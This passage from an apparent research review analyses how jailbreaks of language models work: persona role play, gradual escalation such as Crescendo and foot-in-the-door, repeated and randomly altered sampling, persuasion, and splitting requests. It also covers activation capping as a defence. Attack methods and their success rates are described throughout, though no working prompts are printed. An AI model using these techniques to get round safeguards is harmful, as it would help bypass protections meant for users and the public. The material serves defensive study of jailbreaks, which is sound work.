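Here $h$ is the model's activity at one layer, $v$ is the Assistant Axis and $\tau$ is a threshold. If $v$ has length 1, $\tau$ is 5 and the activity measures 2 along the axis, the formula adds $3v$ to bring it up to 5. It leaves activity above 5 unchanged. Capping activity at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability benchmarks. That cut is relative, so capping is far from a complete defence. A harmful rate of 80% would fall to about 32%.

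Distance from the Assistant doesn't make answers harmful by itself. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across all the roles, distance in one turn correlated only moderately with harmful answers in the next (0.39 to 0.52). Moving away from the Assistant seems to make harmful behaviour possible, and how harmful the answers are then depends heavily on the character.

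The relation between persona and refusal also depends on a model's architecture. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studied models that don't use the transformer design behind most current systems. Strengthening refusal alone left 38.0% of role-play attacks successful, suppressing the persona alone left 79.5%, and doing both left 17.5%. In these models the persona direction pointed mostly away from the refusal direction, whereas in the two transformers tested the two directions were aligned.

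All this internal evidence comes from open models well behind the frontier, and there are only hints about newer systems. In October 2026, Maple and colleagues reported that role-play and template attacks, which they grouped together, were among the most effective categories against eight open-weight models in single-turn tests. Averaged over eleven attacks, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers, and role play was one of several techniques among the other nine. Because the set was curated, it is weak evidence, but it suggests that plain role play may no longer be enough against well-defended products.

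### Onset, examples and persistence

Role play doesn't need a long prompt to work. The role-play prompts of 2023 worked with a few hundred tokens, while many-shot jailbreaking needed dozens to hundreds of demonstrations before Claude 2.0 answered many harmful requests. Shah et al. and Chowdhury et al. compared prompts with and without role play but didn't vary its length, so their results don't show whether a longer description works better. The three components in Chowdhury et al.'s experiment do interact, but each was either present or absent, so the results don't provide a scaling curve.

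Role play also doesn't require showing the model harmful answers. The four settings that Chowdhury and colleagues wrote contain no examples of compliance. A filter that looks for long runs of harmful dialogue will therefore miss role play completely, although the harmful request itself is often stated openly. This difference from many-shot prompts is limited, because Kim and colleagues found that harmless examples, and even filler text, could also weaken refusals in long prompts.

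Models tend to lose an assigned persona as a conversation goes on. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) followed seven models through long dialogues and found that they kept to the persona less and less, especially when the user also wanted a task done. The models' answers drifted back towards those they gave with no persona. Shah and colleagues describe persona modulation as opening an unrestricted mode of conversation, but their automated test scored only the first answer.

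Lu and colleagues saw something similar in a single case. Qwen, playing a corrupt information broker, gave unethical advice at first. A series of ordinary requests for explanations then moved it back to the Assistant's normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. In the team's other conversations, the user's latest message predicted well where the model's next answer would fall on the axis. An attacker who relies on a persona may therefore have to keep renewing it. Many-shot experiments usually end after one answer, so it is hard to say whether the effect of a many-shot prompt lasts longer.

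### Is a many-shot prompt role play by example?

Many-shot jailbreaking can resemble role-play. A transcript in which an assistant answers every harmful question implies a character who does so, and the model may continue to play that character.

Some many-shot tests involve role-play almost by definition. In Anil and colleagues' psychopathy test, the demonstrations were a psychopathic character's answers to a questionnaire. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) used such persona datasets in its many-shot experiments. It treats examples in the prompt and direct changes to a model's activations as two ways of shifting the same internal belief.

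Liu and colleagues' experiments on misaligned advice also support the idea. A written description of a persona could replace the harmful examples. When the prompt presented the harmful examples as a log of an assistant's replies, an explicit instruction to continue in the same style raised the share of misaligned answers from 3.9% to 52.3%. A similar instruction had no such effect with harmless examples. Instructions and demonstrations seem at least partly interchangeable in these experiments.

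But the effect in Gemini was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts, as refusals increased, whereas a many-shot jailbreak is expected to get stronger with more examples. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for demonstrations in open Qwen and Mistral models, even with 128 of them. Kim and colleagues' filler text portrays no character, so any effect it has on refusals isn't due to role play. At most, the evidence supports the claim that many-shot prompts sometimes work as role play, and it is clearer for attitudes than for information that models would normally refuse to give.

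Activation capping could test fairly directly whether demonstrations work by replacing the Assistant. If they do, a model should move further along the axis as the number of demonstrations grows, and capping should weaken a many-shot attack about as much as it weakens a persona jailbreak. Lu and colleagues tried capping on persona jailbreaks and on conversations that drifted, but not on many-shot attacks. A tester could also ask the model unrelated, harmless questions after the demonstrations. A model that has taken on a new character should answer these differently too, whereas one that has only learned to stop refusing should answer them normally.

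Another test combines the two methods. Suppose a persona description has the same effect as $k$ demonstrations. With the floor $K$ set to zero, the many-shot power law becomes $C(n+k)^{-\alpha}$, and the description should matter less as $n$ grows. With invented values of $k = 32$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, it would lower the negative log-probability by 29% at 32 demonstrations but by only 6% at 256. If the persona instead works separately, by lowering $C$, the percentage reduction would be the same at both lengths. The tester would have to keep the description next to the final question in every prompt, because an instruction at the start of a very long prompt might lose influence for reasons unrelated to the persona.

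## Does gradual escalation work in the same way?

An attacker can write an entire many-shot or role-play prompt in advance, whereas in gradual escalation each message builds on the model's last reply. The context comes to include compliant answers, as in many-shot jailbreaking, but the model wrote these answers, there are few of them, and they all concern one topic.

### What the earlier turns contribute

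Crescendo starts with a harmless question and refers back to the model's own replies to reach content the model would otherwise refuse. Russinovich and colleagues tested how much the earlier turns matter on Llama 2 70B, using a mild example in which three questions led up to a paragraph containing a swear word. Because this model usually began refusals with "I" and compliant answers with "Sure", they used the probabilities of those two words to estimate whether it would comply.

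| Questions already answered | Next request | Estimated compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Second question | 36.2% |
| First | Second question | 99.99% |
| Second | Third question | 17.3% |
| First and second | Third question | 99.9% |
| First and second | Third question, naming the word | Under 1% |

Leaving out the first question, which only asked about profanity in general, cut compliance with the third from 99.9% to 17.3%. But a request that named the word almost always failed even after the same earlier turns, so those turns did not make the model comply with requests in general. A many-shot prompt has a broader effect because it can get answers to requests that the attacker states openly.

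The team then added the model's last reply to the context one sentence at a time. Compliance became more likely as the reply grew, except where a sentence noted that the word was controversial. The probability still reached 100% when the team left out the most influential sentence, so the effect did not depend on any one sentence. However, these results all come from one request to one model, and they measure how likely the model was to begin with an agreeable word, not whether it would complete the answer.

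Some of Crescendo's recorded successes involve no escalation. Russinovich and colleagues ran an automated version on 15 tasks against five models and listed the fewest turns needed for each success. In 13 of the 75 combinations of model and task, one turn was enough. Nine of those 13 were opinion pieces about climate change, a politician's health or vaccines, which the models were apparently willing to write with little persuasion. A sexually explicit scene, by contrast, took ten turns with Claude 3, and the tool never obtained it from GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. An overall success rate for Crescendo combines easy tasks with hard ones.

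### Real replies and invented ones

Foot-in-the-door attacks closely resemble Crescendo. The name comes from a 1966 psychology experiment, in which people who had displayed a small safe-driving sign became much more willing to install a large, obtrusive one. Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Foot-In-The-Door*. Their method plans a series of requests, each slightly more harmful than the last, and adds repair steps for when the model refuses or answers too cautiously. Unlike in Crescendo, the requests themselves become openly harmful.

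Weng and colleagues report an average success rate of 94% across seven models on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They allowed three attempts per request, and the attack used 16 queries on average. The idea came from psychology, but that isn't evidence that models feel any pressure to be consistent, since pattern completion would predict the same behaviour.

Like many-shot jailbreaking, gradual escalation can work even when the target model did not write the earlier replies itself. Weng and colleagues gave other models complete conversations from attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. These copied conversations succeeded on 76% of requests with Mistral 7B, 74% with Qwen 2 7B and 70% with GPT-4o mini. Running the attack directly on those models succeeded on 95% or 96%.

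Most of the effect therefore survived when another model had written the replies. The drop of about 20 to 25 points doesn't show that authorship matters, because a copied conversation also can't adapt to the new model's refusals. When Russinovich and colleagues reused only the attacker's questions, those that had worked on one model usually worked on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro too, even though some referred to replies the new model had never given. But on the hardest tasks, the reused questions almost never worked.

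For the target model, a copied conversation is an invented dialogue with harmful demonstrations, much like a short many-shot prompt. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the replies in Weng and colleagues' conversations on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 2.32 at the first step to 4.23 at the twelfth. Yet in the original many-shot experiments, even 16 demonstrations had little effect on Claude 2.0's answers to malicious requests.

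The comparison is rough because the models differ. But if escalation and many-shot jailbreaking share a mechanism, a turn of escalation must have a much larger effect than a typical demonstration. That is plausible, because every turn leads towards the final request, while most many-shot demonstrations concern a different request.

The two attacks also seem to scale differently. Anil and colleagues found no plateau in the success of many-shot jailbreaking as they added demonstrations, whereas the success of foot-in-the-door attacks rose with the number of steps and then levelled off. They may have levelled off only because they already succeeded more than 90% of the time, which left little room to improve.

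Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to need fewer demonstrations in many-shot jailbreaking, but Russinovich and colleagues found Llama 2 7B and 70B about equally vulnerable to Crescendo, although they had expected a difference. Two sizes of one model are too few to establish a rule, but the result gives no sign that escalation works better on larger models because they learn faster in context.

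### Amount or order?

An escalating conversation is both long and carefully ordered, so its success doesn't show which property matters. Any long context might weaken refusals, as Kim and colleagues' filler text did, or the order might be essential because each request has to look like a small step from the one before. Li and colleagues call these the accumulation and organisation hypotheses, and in August 2026 they reported two experiments meant to distinguish them.

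The first used the JailbreakBench requests against four models. The attacker either asked directly, repeated the request up to ten times with new wording after each refusal, or used Weng and colleagues' method for up to ten turns. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as a success.

| Target model | Direct request | Repeated request | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
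| Llama-3 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

Repeating the request added between 2 and 6 percentage points, while escalation added between 39 and 62. The number of messages can't explain the difference. The amount of text might, because refusals are usually much shorter than answers. Escalation also fills the context with compliant answers, whereas repeating the request apparently fills it with refusals, which would make another refusal more likely. Li and colleagues describe the repeated requests as a multi-turn interaction, which implies that the refusals stayed in the context.

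The repair steps also contributed to escalation's success. When Weng and colleagues removed them from their method, its success rate fell from 98% to 59% on Llama 3 8B and from 92% to 75% on Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues ran the method in its default configuration, so their 0.96 on Llama-3 reflects both the planned order and the repair steps that recover from refusals.

The choice of judge adds more uncertainty. When Zhang and colleagues ran the foot-in-the-door attack on Llama 3 8B, it succeeded on 93.1% of requests according to the attack's own judge, but on only 25.2% when three judges had to agree. Crescendo's rate fell much less, from 61.0% to 52.8%. Li and colleagues used a different judge, so their figures might not fall as much under a stricter one. Still, a lenient judge may favour escalation, since it can count a long answer on the right topic as a success, but not a refusal.

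The second experiment gives a better test of order. Li and colleagues adapted an earlier attack in which several lead-up questions come before the real request. The questions came from a dataset that rates each one for malice, and every conversation had the same number of turns. In each one, the lead-up questions either rose steadily in malice, stayed low throughout, or covered the full range in shuffled order. The table shows the success rates for 50 final requests.

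| Target model | Rising malice | Low malice throughout | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Vicuna 13B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Mistral | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| ChatGLM | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

Li and colleagues write that rising malice worked best on all seven models, and by the widest margin on well-defended ones such as ChatGLM and Llama-3. In the table, however, rising malice only ties with low malice on both Vicuna models, and with the shuffled order on Mistral. Its lead over low malice on ChatGLM is four requests out of 50, which could easily be chance.

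The models also seem to differ in what they respond to. Rising and shuffled questions cover the same levels of malice, so comparing them isolates the effect of order. Comparing rising questions with low-malice ones, which also start gently, shows the effect of adding more harmful questions.

On the Vicuna models, order matters a lot and the harmful questions add nothing. A harmful question near the start may provoke a refusal that affects everything after it. If so, a rising order works simply because it avoids an early refusal. On Gemma, the harmful questions help, but their order makes little difference. The attack needs both harmful questions and a rising order only on Llama-3, as the foot-in-the-door idea predicts. On that model, low-malice questions and shuffled questions each do about half as well as a rising series.

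Li and colleagues also report a "relative ASR gain" for each case (ASR is the attack success rate), but they don't say what the gain is relative to. It looks like the final rate minus a starting rate. On Llama-3 with rising malice, the final rate and the gain are both 0.82, and on Mistral they are 1.00 and 0.32, so the starting rate would be zero on Llama-3 and 0.68 on Mistral.

This starting rate is probably not the success rate of a direct request. A direct request doesn't depend on the lead-up, so its rate should be the same in all three conditions. The implied starting rates match for rising and low malice on every model, but the shuffled order gives a different rate on four of the seven, including 0.40 instead of zero on ChatGLM. The starting rate may instead come from an early point in each conversation, when the rising and low-malice versions would still be alike. If so, the gain leaves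 out any effect the conversation had before that point.

Even with that uncertainty, a lead-up that never escalates produces most of the improvement. Averaged over the seven models, the gain is 0.64 with low-malice questions and 0.76 with rising malice, a share of about 85%. The share is lower on the models where escalation helps most, at 56% on Llama-3 and 66% on Gemma.

Low-malice questions can still be harmful, however, and the experiment didn't compare them with unrelated text of equal length. It therefore can't show whether they work because they are gentle, because they lead up to the topic, or because they make the conversation longer. Kim and colleagues' results make the last possibility worth testing, although their prompts were far longer than a few turns of conversation.

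Weng and colleagues studied the same problem by deleting parts of a successful conversation. When the number of questions was the same, keeping the later ones preserved more of the attack's success than keeping the early ones, so the amount of conversation isn't all that matters. But the later turns are also the most harmful, so their content could explain the result as much as their order.

Li and colleagues conclude only that their results are consistent with the organisation of the context having some effect beyond its amount. That seems right, at least for some models. A stronger claim, that escalation works mainly through its order, would not fit the Vicuna and Gemma results. The experiments also do not compare escalation with many-shot jailbreaking, because the systematisation excludes single prompts that contain invented dialogue.

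### Is it only repeated sampling?

A more sceptical explanation is that multi-turn attacks succeed mostly because they give the attacker more tries. A language model's output is partly random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. The conversation itself might contribute very little.

This objection is hard to dismiss for some published comparisons. *AutoAdv* (2025), which describes an automated multi-turn attack, reports 86% success over five turns against 35% for a single turn, and attributes the improvement to gradual steering and to defences that erode as the conversation continues. But suppose that each turn were an independent attempt with a 35% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in five would be

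$$1 - (1 - 0.35)^5 \approx 0.88$$

Chance alone could therefore produce slightly more than the reported rate, with no steering or erosion. The comparison can't rule out this explanation, though the calculation doesn't show that it is correct.

*M2S* (2025) cites a comparison with a similar weakness. Human attackers using several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, while automated single-turn attacks on strong defences had single-digit success rates. The human and automated attacks differed in skill and effort as well as in the number of turns.

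Li and colleagues' first experiment does not clearly answer the objection, even though asking up to ten times barely helped. On GPT-4o, repetition reached only 18%, but ten independent attempts at the direct rate of 12% would succeed 72% of the time, which is almost exactly what escalation achieved. The same calculation gives 98% for Llama-3 and 40% for Llama-3.3-70B, where escalation reached 96% and 44%. Only DeepSeek-V3 is clearly different, with a calculated rate of nearly 100% against 82% for escalation.

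The match may well be a coincidence. The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success, but models answer some requests readily and refuse others almost every time. If GPT-4o always answered 12% of the requests and never answered the rest, a thousand attempts would still succeed on only 12%. The actual result for repetition is close to that extreme. However, the earlier refusals probably made each new attempt less likely to succeed, which would not happen in separate conversations.

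The missing control is to send the model each request many times, in a new conversation each time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes such a baseline, in which Llama 2 7B Chat receives 50 requests in their original wording, 100 times each. It also notes that always taking the model's most likely answer hides the variation that users normally see. A test run that way would underestimate the effect of repetition.

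Repeated attempts raise Crescendo's success rate. Russinovich and colleagues ran the automated attack ten times on each of 50 tasks against GPT-4. It succeeded 56.2% of the time on average, but at least once on 98% of the tasks. Their version of many-shot jailbreaking gained more from repetition, rising from 37.0% to 86.0%. If repeated sampling is a reason to doubt multi-turn results, it is equally a reason to doubt many-shot results that count the best of several attempts.

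Retries within a conversation matter less. Russinovich and colleagues varied how many times the attacker could backtrack after GPT-4 refused. Attempts to get an article about a politician's health succeeded every time without retries, but an extremist manifesto was difficult to obtain without them. Allowing more turns only partly made up for having fewer retries.

Zhang and colleagues tested the objection more directly by cutting the budgets of five multi-turn attacks from up to 50 interactions with the model to ten, with no restarts and at most three retries per turn. The success rates of three attacks fell by between 12 and 36 percentage points, so extra tries did account for much of their success. The foot-in-the-door attack's rate fell by at most 7.5 points, and Crescendo's changed by between −3.2 and +5.0 points, depending on the model.

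The same study found that how an attack writes its questions matters more than its rules for retrying. Replacing Crescendo's question-writing with another attack's reduced success substantially, while changing the retry rules had moderate effects. If Crescendo worked mainly through repeated sampling, one would expect the retry rules to matter more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Crescendo may do well because it adapts each question to the model's replies. However, even the restricted budget allowed ten interactions, and the study did not compare the attacks with ten plain requests.

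The probabilities from the swear-word test are harder to explain as repeated sampling, because Russinovich and colleagues read them directly from the model, so extra attempts could not inflate them. Removing one earlier exchange cut the estimated chance of compliance from 99.9% to 17.3%, so context changed the odds of each attempt, at least in that conversation. The sceptic can fairly reply that writing a swear word is very different from the requests that safety training is mainly meant to stop, and a convincing answer would need the same measurements on those requests.

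## Do interrogation-style question sequences work in the same way?

Interrogation-style question sequences mostly work differently. Many-shot jailbreaking, role play and gradual escalation all depend on what is in the context when the model answers. An attacker who keeps asking questions may instead rely on chance, or on combining answers that the model never sees together.

The table separates the mechanisms that people group together as interrogation. In-context learning here means only learning from examples or earlier replies in the prompt. If it included every effect of a prompt, it would cover every jailbreak, and the term would be no help in telling them apart.

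| Mechanism | Earlier replies in the model's context | Depends on in-context learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again in a new conversation | None | No |
| Asking again in the same conversation | Refusals | No; the refusals probably work against the attacker |
| Rephrasing after a refusal | None or refusals | No |
| Persuasion | Usually none | Mostly not; one technique is an exception |
| Splitting a request within one conversation | Answers to earlier parts | Possibly |
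| Splitting a request across conversations | None | No |

*Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs* (2023) compares its method to coercive interrogation, but it is not an in-context method and needs access to the model's output probabilities.

### Asking again

An attacker who repeats a request in a new conversation relies only on the randomness of the model's output. The context contains none of the earlier refusals, so the model has nothing to learn from. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

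$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a single attempt has a 2% chance $p$ of succeeding (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, even though the model is just as likely to refuse the fiftieth attempt as the first.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* includes a baseline that repeats each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. After one attempt per request, none of three automated judges found a success. After 100 attempts per request, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% according to a keyword filter, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. An informal manual check put the figure at about 42%.

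The keyword filter looked only for refusal phrases, and some of the answers it accepted were incoherent. Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, then after 100 independent attempts per request it would report a success for about 63% of requests, even if the model never complied.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of each request between attempts. They tried up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 HarmBench requests and manually reviewed the apparent successes. The attack succeeded on 78% of the requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% with GPT-4o. A single attempt with the original wording succeeded on 0.6% of the requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

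With 500 attempts per request, randomly altered prompts succeeded on 24% to 68% of requests across three models, 3.5 to 22 times the rate for repeating the same prompt unaltered. But Hughes and colleagues did not find particular alterations that reliably got past refusals. When they resubmitted altered text prompts that had worked, only about 30% of the new responses were harmful.

### A different power law

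As the number of attempts $N$ grew, the attack success rate (ASR) in these experiments roughly followed

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model. It looks like the many-shot law, but $N$ counts separate attempts, not demonstrations within a prompt. The left-hand side comes from the share of requests that eventually succeed, whereas the many-shot law tracks the probability of a particular harmful answer.

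The causes differ too. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that for any single request, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail should shrink exponentially, as $(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Data from Hughes and colleagues confirmed this. The power law appears only in the average over many requests, because a few very difficult ones keep failing long after the others have succeeded.

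An invented example shows the effect. The average chance of success per attempt is 2% in both columns, but in the right-hand column the chance is spread evenly between 0% and 4% across requests. Each entry is the share of requests that have not yet succeeded.

| Attempts per request | Every request at 2% | Requests spread from 0% to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 43% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.03% | 6.2% |
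| 800 | Under 0.0001% | 3.1% |

From 200 attempts onwards, the right-hand figure halves each time the number of attempts doubles. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, though no individual request follows it.

Llama 3 8B fits this explanation. Every request to that model succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so no extremely difficult requests slowed the average, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

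Researchers still disagree about exactly how success rates grow with repeated attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that $p$ follows a beta distribution across requests, which produces a power law. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that growth becomes exponential when an attack pushes a model strongly enough towards unsafe answers. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, rejects a clean power law. In tests on five open models, the exponent drifted as attempts increased, and Biroli argues that the apparent switch to exponential growth may only reflect the limited number of requests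 in the test set.

None of this affects the contrast with many-shot jailbreaking. When a tester repeats a request, its chance of success on each attempt stays the same, while in many-shot jailbreaking that chance rises with the number of demonstrations.

The two effects can also add up. Hughes and colleagues found that a prompt with 100 demonstrations, used alone, succeeded on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding the demonstrations to repeated, randomly altered attempts reduced the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. This is the expected result if the demonstrations raise $p$ and repetition increases $k$.

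### Rephrasing after a refusal

Rephrasing a request gives the attacker another chance to succeed, and it can also change how likely the model is to comply. Within a single conversation, it seems to help little. When Li and colleagues compared rephrasing with escalation, rephrasing added only 2 to 6 percentage points to the success rate of a direct request, perhaps because the earlier refusals made another refusal more likely.

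Starting a new conversation removes those refusals from the context, so rephrasing becomes a search for wording that works. In the automated attack PAIR, a second language model revises the prompt based on earlier attempts. Any learning from examples then happens in the attacker's model, and the target doesn't need the earlier attempts in its context.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested a similar search in which the target model itself rewrote each request, for up to five rounds. On Vicuna 7B, five parallel searches succeeded on 64% of requests and a single search on 16%, according to the language-model judge. The single search had both fewer starting points and fewer attempts, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

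Rewriting may also lose the original question. On Qwen3 8B, the keyword filter counted this attack as successful on all 50 requests, but the language-model judge counted only two. The rewrites may have softened the requests so much that a harmless answer could satisfy them, although the experiment didn't test for this.

Security vendors' claims that attackers can "profile" a model by questioning it are best treated as unproven. A convincing test would compare an attacker who uses such a profile with one who uses the same number of queries simply to repeat requests. Hughes and colleagues also found that the requests that were hardest for one model tended to be hard for others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. An attacker's profile of a model may therefore partly reflect which requests are hard across models.

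### Persuasion

Research on persuasion as a jailbreak largely began in 2024 with *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. According to Giarrusso and colleagues' summary, its taxonomy groups forty techniques into thirteen strategies, ranging from logical argument and claims of authority to urgency and coercion.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recently tested five of these techniques on small open models. Another model, Qwen3-30B, rewrote each request in five ways, and the attack counted as a success if a language-model judge passed any of the five answers. It succeeded on 22% of requests with Llama 2 7B, 36% with Qwen3 8B and 100% with Vicuna 7B. Sending each request once, without rewriting it, succeeded on 0%, 0% and 24%.

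These figures probably overstate how well persuasion works. The attack had five tries, while the plain request had one, and Qwen3-30B both wrote the persuasive versions and judged the answers. The trained classifier found no successes on Llama 2 and very few on Qwen3.

A team at the Wharton School ran much larger experiments with matched controls. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found that persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with objectionable requests from 33.3% to 72.0%. For *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), the team asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning enabled, for help making six regulated substances. For each of seven persuasion principles, the team wrote one prompt that used the principle and a similar one that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination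 of model, substance and prompt, or 126,000 in total.

Average compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table gives the results for each principle.

| Principle | Control | With persuasion | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity (shared identity) | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
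| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Commitment, the most effective principle, is the foot-in-the-door technique. The model first answers an easier, related question, so its context already contains its own compliant reply when the user makes the real request. This is gradual escalation in two steps, and in-context learning could explain it. The control in the published example contains no earlier exchange, so the comparison can't show whether the result comes from anything like commitment or just from having a relevant answer in the context. If commitment is excluded, the average increase falls from 16 points to about 12.

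The published examples for the other six principles contain no earlier reply from the model. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from human text how people respond to social cues, and that training on human feedback then rewards cooperative behaviour. If so, the prompt triggers an association already stored in the weights, and the model doesn't need to learn anything from the prompt. However, the researchers say they don't know exactly why persuasion works.

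Some of these cues overlap with role play because they change who appears to be asking. In one case described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with a request about one steroid rose from 6% to 66% when the supposed asker changed from a stranger to a family member. Several of the published prompts, including controls, also assign the model a role in a short scene, so the experiment partly measures persuasion added to role play.

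The rest of the prompt's wording seems to matter a great deal. Compliance in the control conditions ranged from 19% to 57% with the same models and substances, a gap more than twice the average effect of persuasion. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the results as a general ranking of the persuasion principles.

The researchers also chose substances that the models sometimes refused to help with and sometimes didn't. This makes changes easier to measure, but it doesn't show whether persuasion works on requests that models almost always refuse. The smaller effect in 2026 also doesn't show that reasoning helped, because the 2025 experiment used an easier request and a smaller model.

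*IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested persuasion on open models in several Indian languages and found a different order of effectiveness. Endorsements from authority, misrepresentation and logical appeals were among the strongest techniques. Attacks worked better in English and Hindi than in languages the models handled less well. The lower success rates in those languages often reflected poor comprehension rather than better safety training, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo's apparent resistance to Base64.

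### Splitting a request

An attacker who splits a request may never have to overcome a refusal, because the harm lies only in the combination of the parts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) expresses this as

$$\bigcup_{i \in I} c_i \models h$$

where $h$ is a harmful aim, $c_i$ is the content of message $i$, and $I$ is some subset of the messages. Together the messages in $I$ imply the aim. In the benchmark's harder cases, every other request is harmless and unrelated.

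Each answer may be proper on its own. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) includes ordinary users who ask for the same operations as the attacker but never assemble the rest. A model that refused these questions would also refuse legitimate requests.

If the attacker puts each part of a harmful request in a separate conversation, in-context learning can't connect them, because only the attacker sees all the answers. Within one conversation, earlier answers might make the model more likely to answer the next question, as in gradual escalation, or they might reveal the purpose and lead the model to refuse. The misuse-monitoring benchmark also allows for the worse possibility that an AI agent infers a harmful aim from some of the parts and starts acting on it before the rest arrive.

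An attacker who splits a request into several questions needs every necessary part of the answer, whereas one who repeats the same request needs only one success. In a hypothetical case where the model answers each part correctly 95% of the time, independently, the attacker gets all of five parts 77% of the time and all of ten parts 60% of the time. Retries would raise both figures, but the attacker also has to divide the task correctly and combine the answers.

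There is much less measured evidence for splitting across conversations than for the other mechanisms. Li and colleagues describe published methods that divide a program into functions or assign the dividing, answering and combining to separate models. They analyse these methods but don't test them, because they found no implementation suitable for a controlled experiment. They also say that current evaluations cover such attacks least.

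A useful test would have to evaluate the combined result, because a judge that reads one reply at a time could find nothing wrong with a successful attack. It would also need to measure how much the attacker could produce without the target model, because if another model divides the task and assembles the answers, it may supply some of the harmful content.

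## Is there one mechanism behind all four?

A single mechanism probably doesn't explain all four. Repeating a request in new conversations works by chance, so no theory of how context changes a model can explain it. Most of the other methods do work through the context, and researchers have offered three explanations that might cover several of them. The context may act as evidence about how the model should behave, act as a temporary form of fine-tuning, or keep the model from recognising harm. The first explanation, called belief updating, is the most precise and the best tested.

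### Belief updating

According to the belief-updating account, a model starts with a probability for each way of behaving, such as cautiously or recklessly, and updates these probabilities roughly by Bayes' rule as it processes the prompt. "Belief" here means only a probability that researchers infer from the model's outputs. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) makes the same assumption in its study of defences.

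In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. If $p$ is the probability of a behaviour after $N$ demonstrations of it, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the behaviour, which is zero when $p$ is 50% and negative when $p$ is lower. On the right, $b$ is the prior log-odds, before any demonstrations. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much evidence the demonstrations provide, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the evidence from each further demonstration shrinks.

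An ideal Bayesian learner would give every demonstration equal weight here, so the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. Bigelow and colleagues assumed slower growth to match the power law that Anil and colleagues had measured, so the slowdown doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. If the $n$th demonstration adds evidence in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$, the total after $N$ demonstrations grows roughly as $N^{1-\alpha}$.

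This example applies the formula to invented numbers. The prior log-odds are −6 and the evidence is $0.75\sqrt{N}$, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. The table also shows the effect of raising the prior log-odds by 3.

| Demonstrations | Evidence | Probability with a prior of −6 | Probability with a prior of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.1% | 18.2% |
| 16 | 3 | 4.7% | 50% |
| 64 | 6 | 50% | 95.3% |
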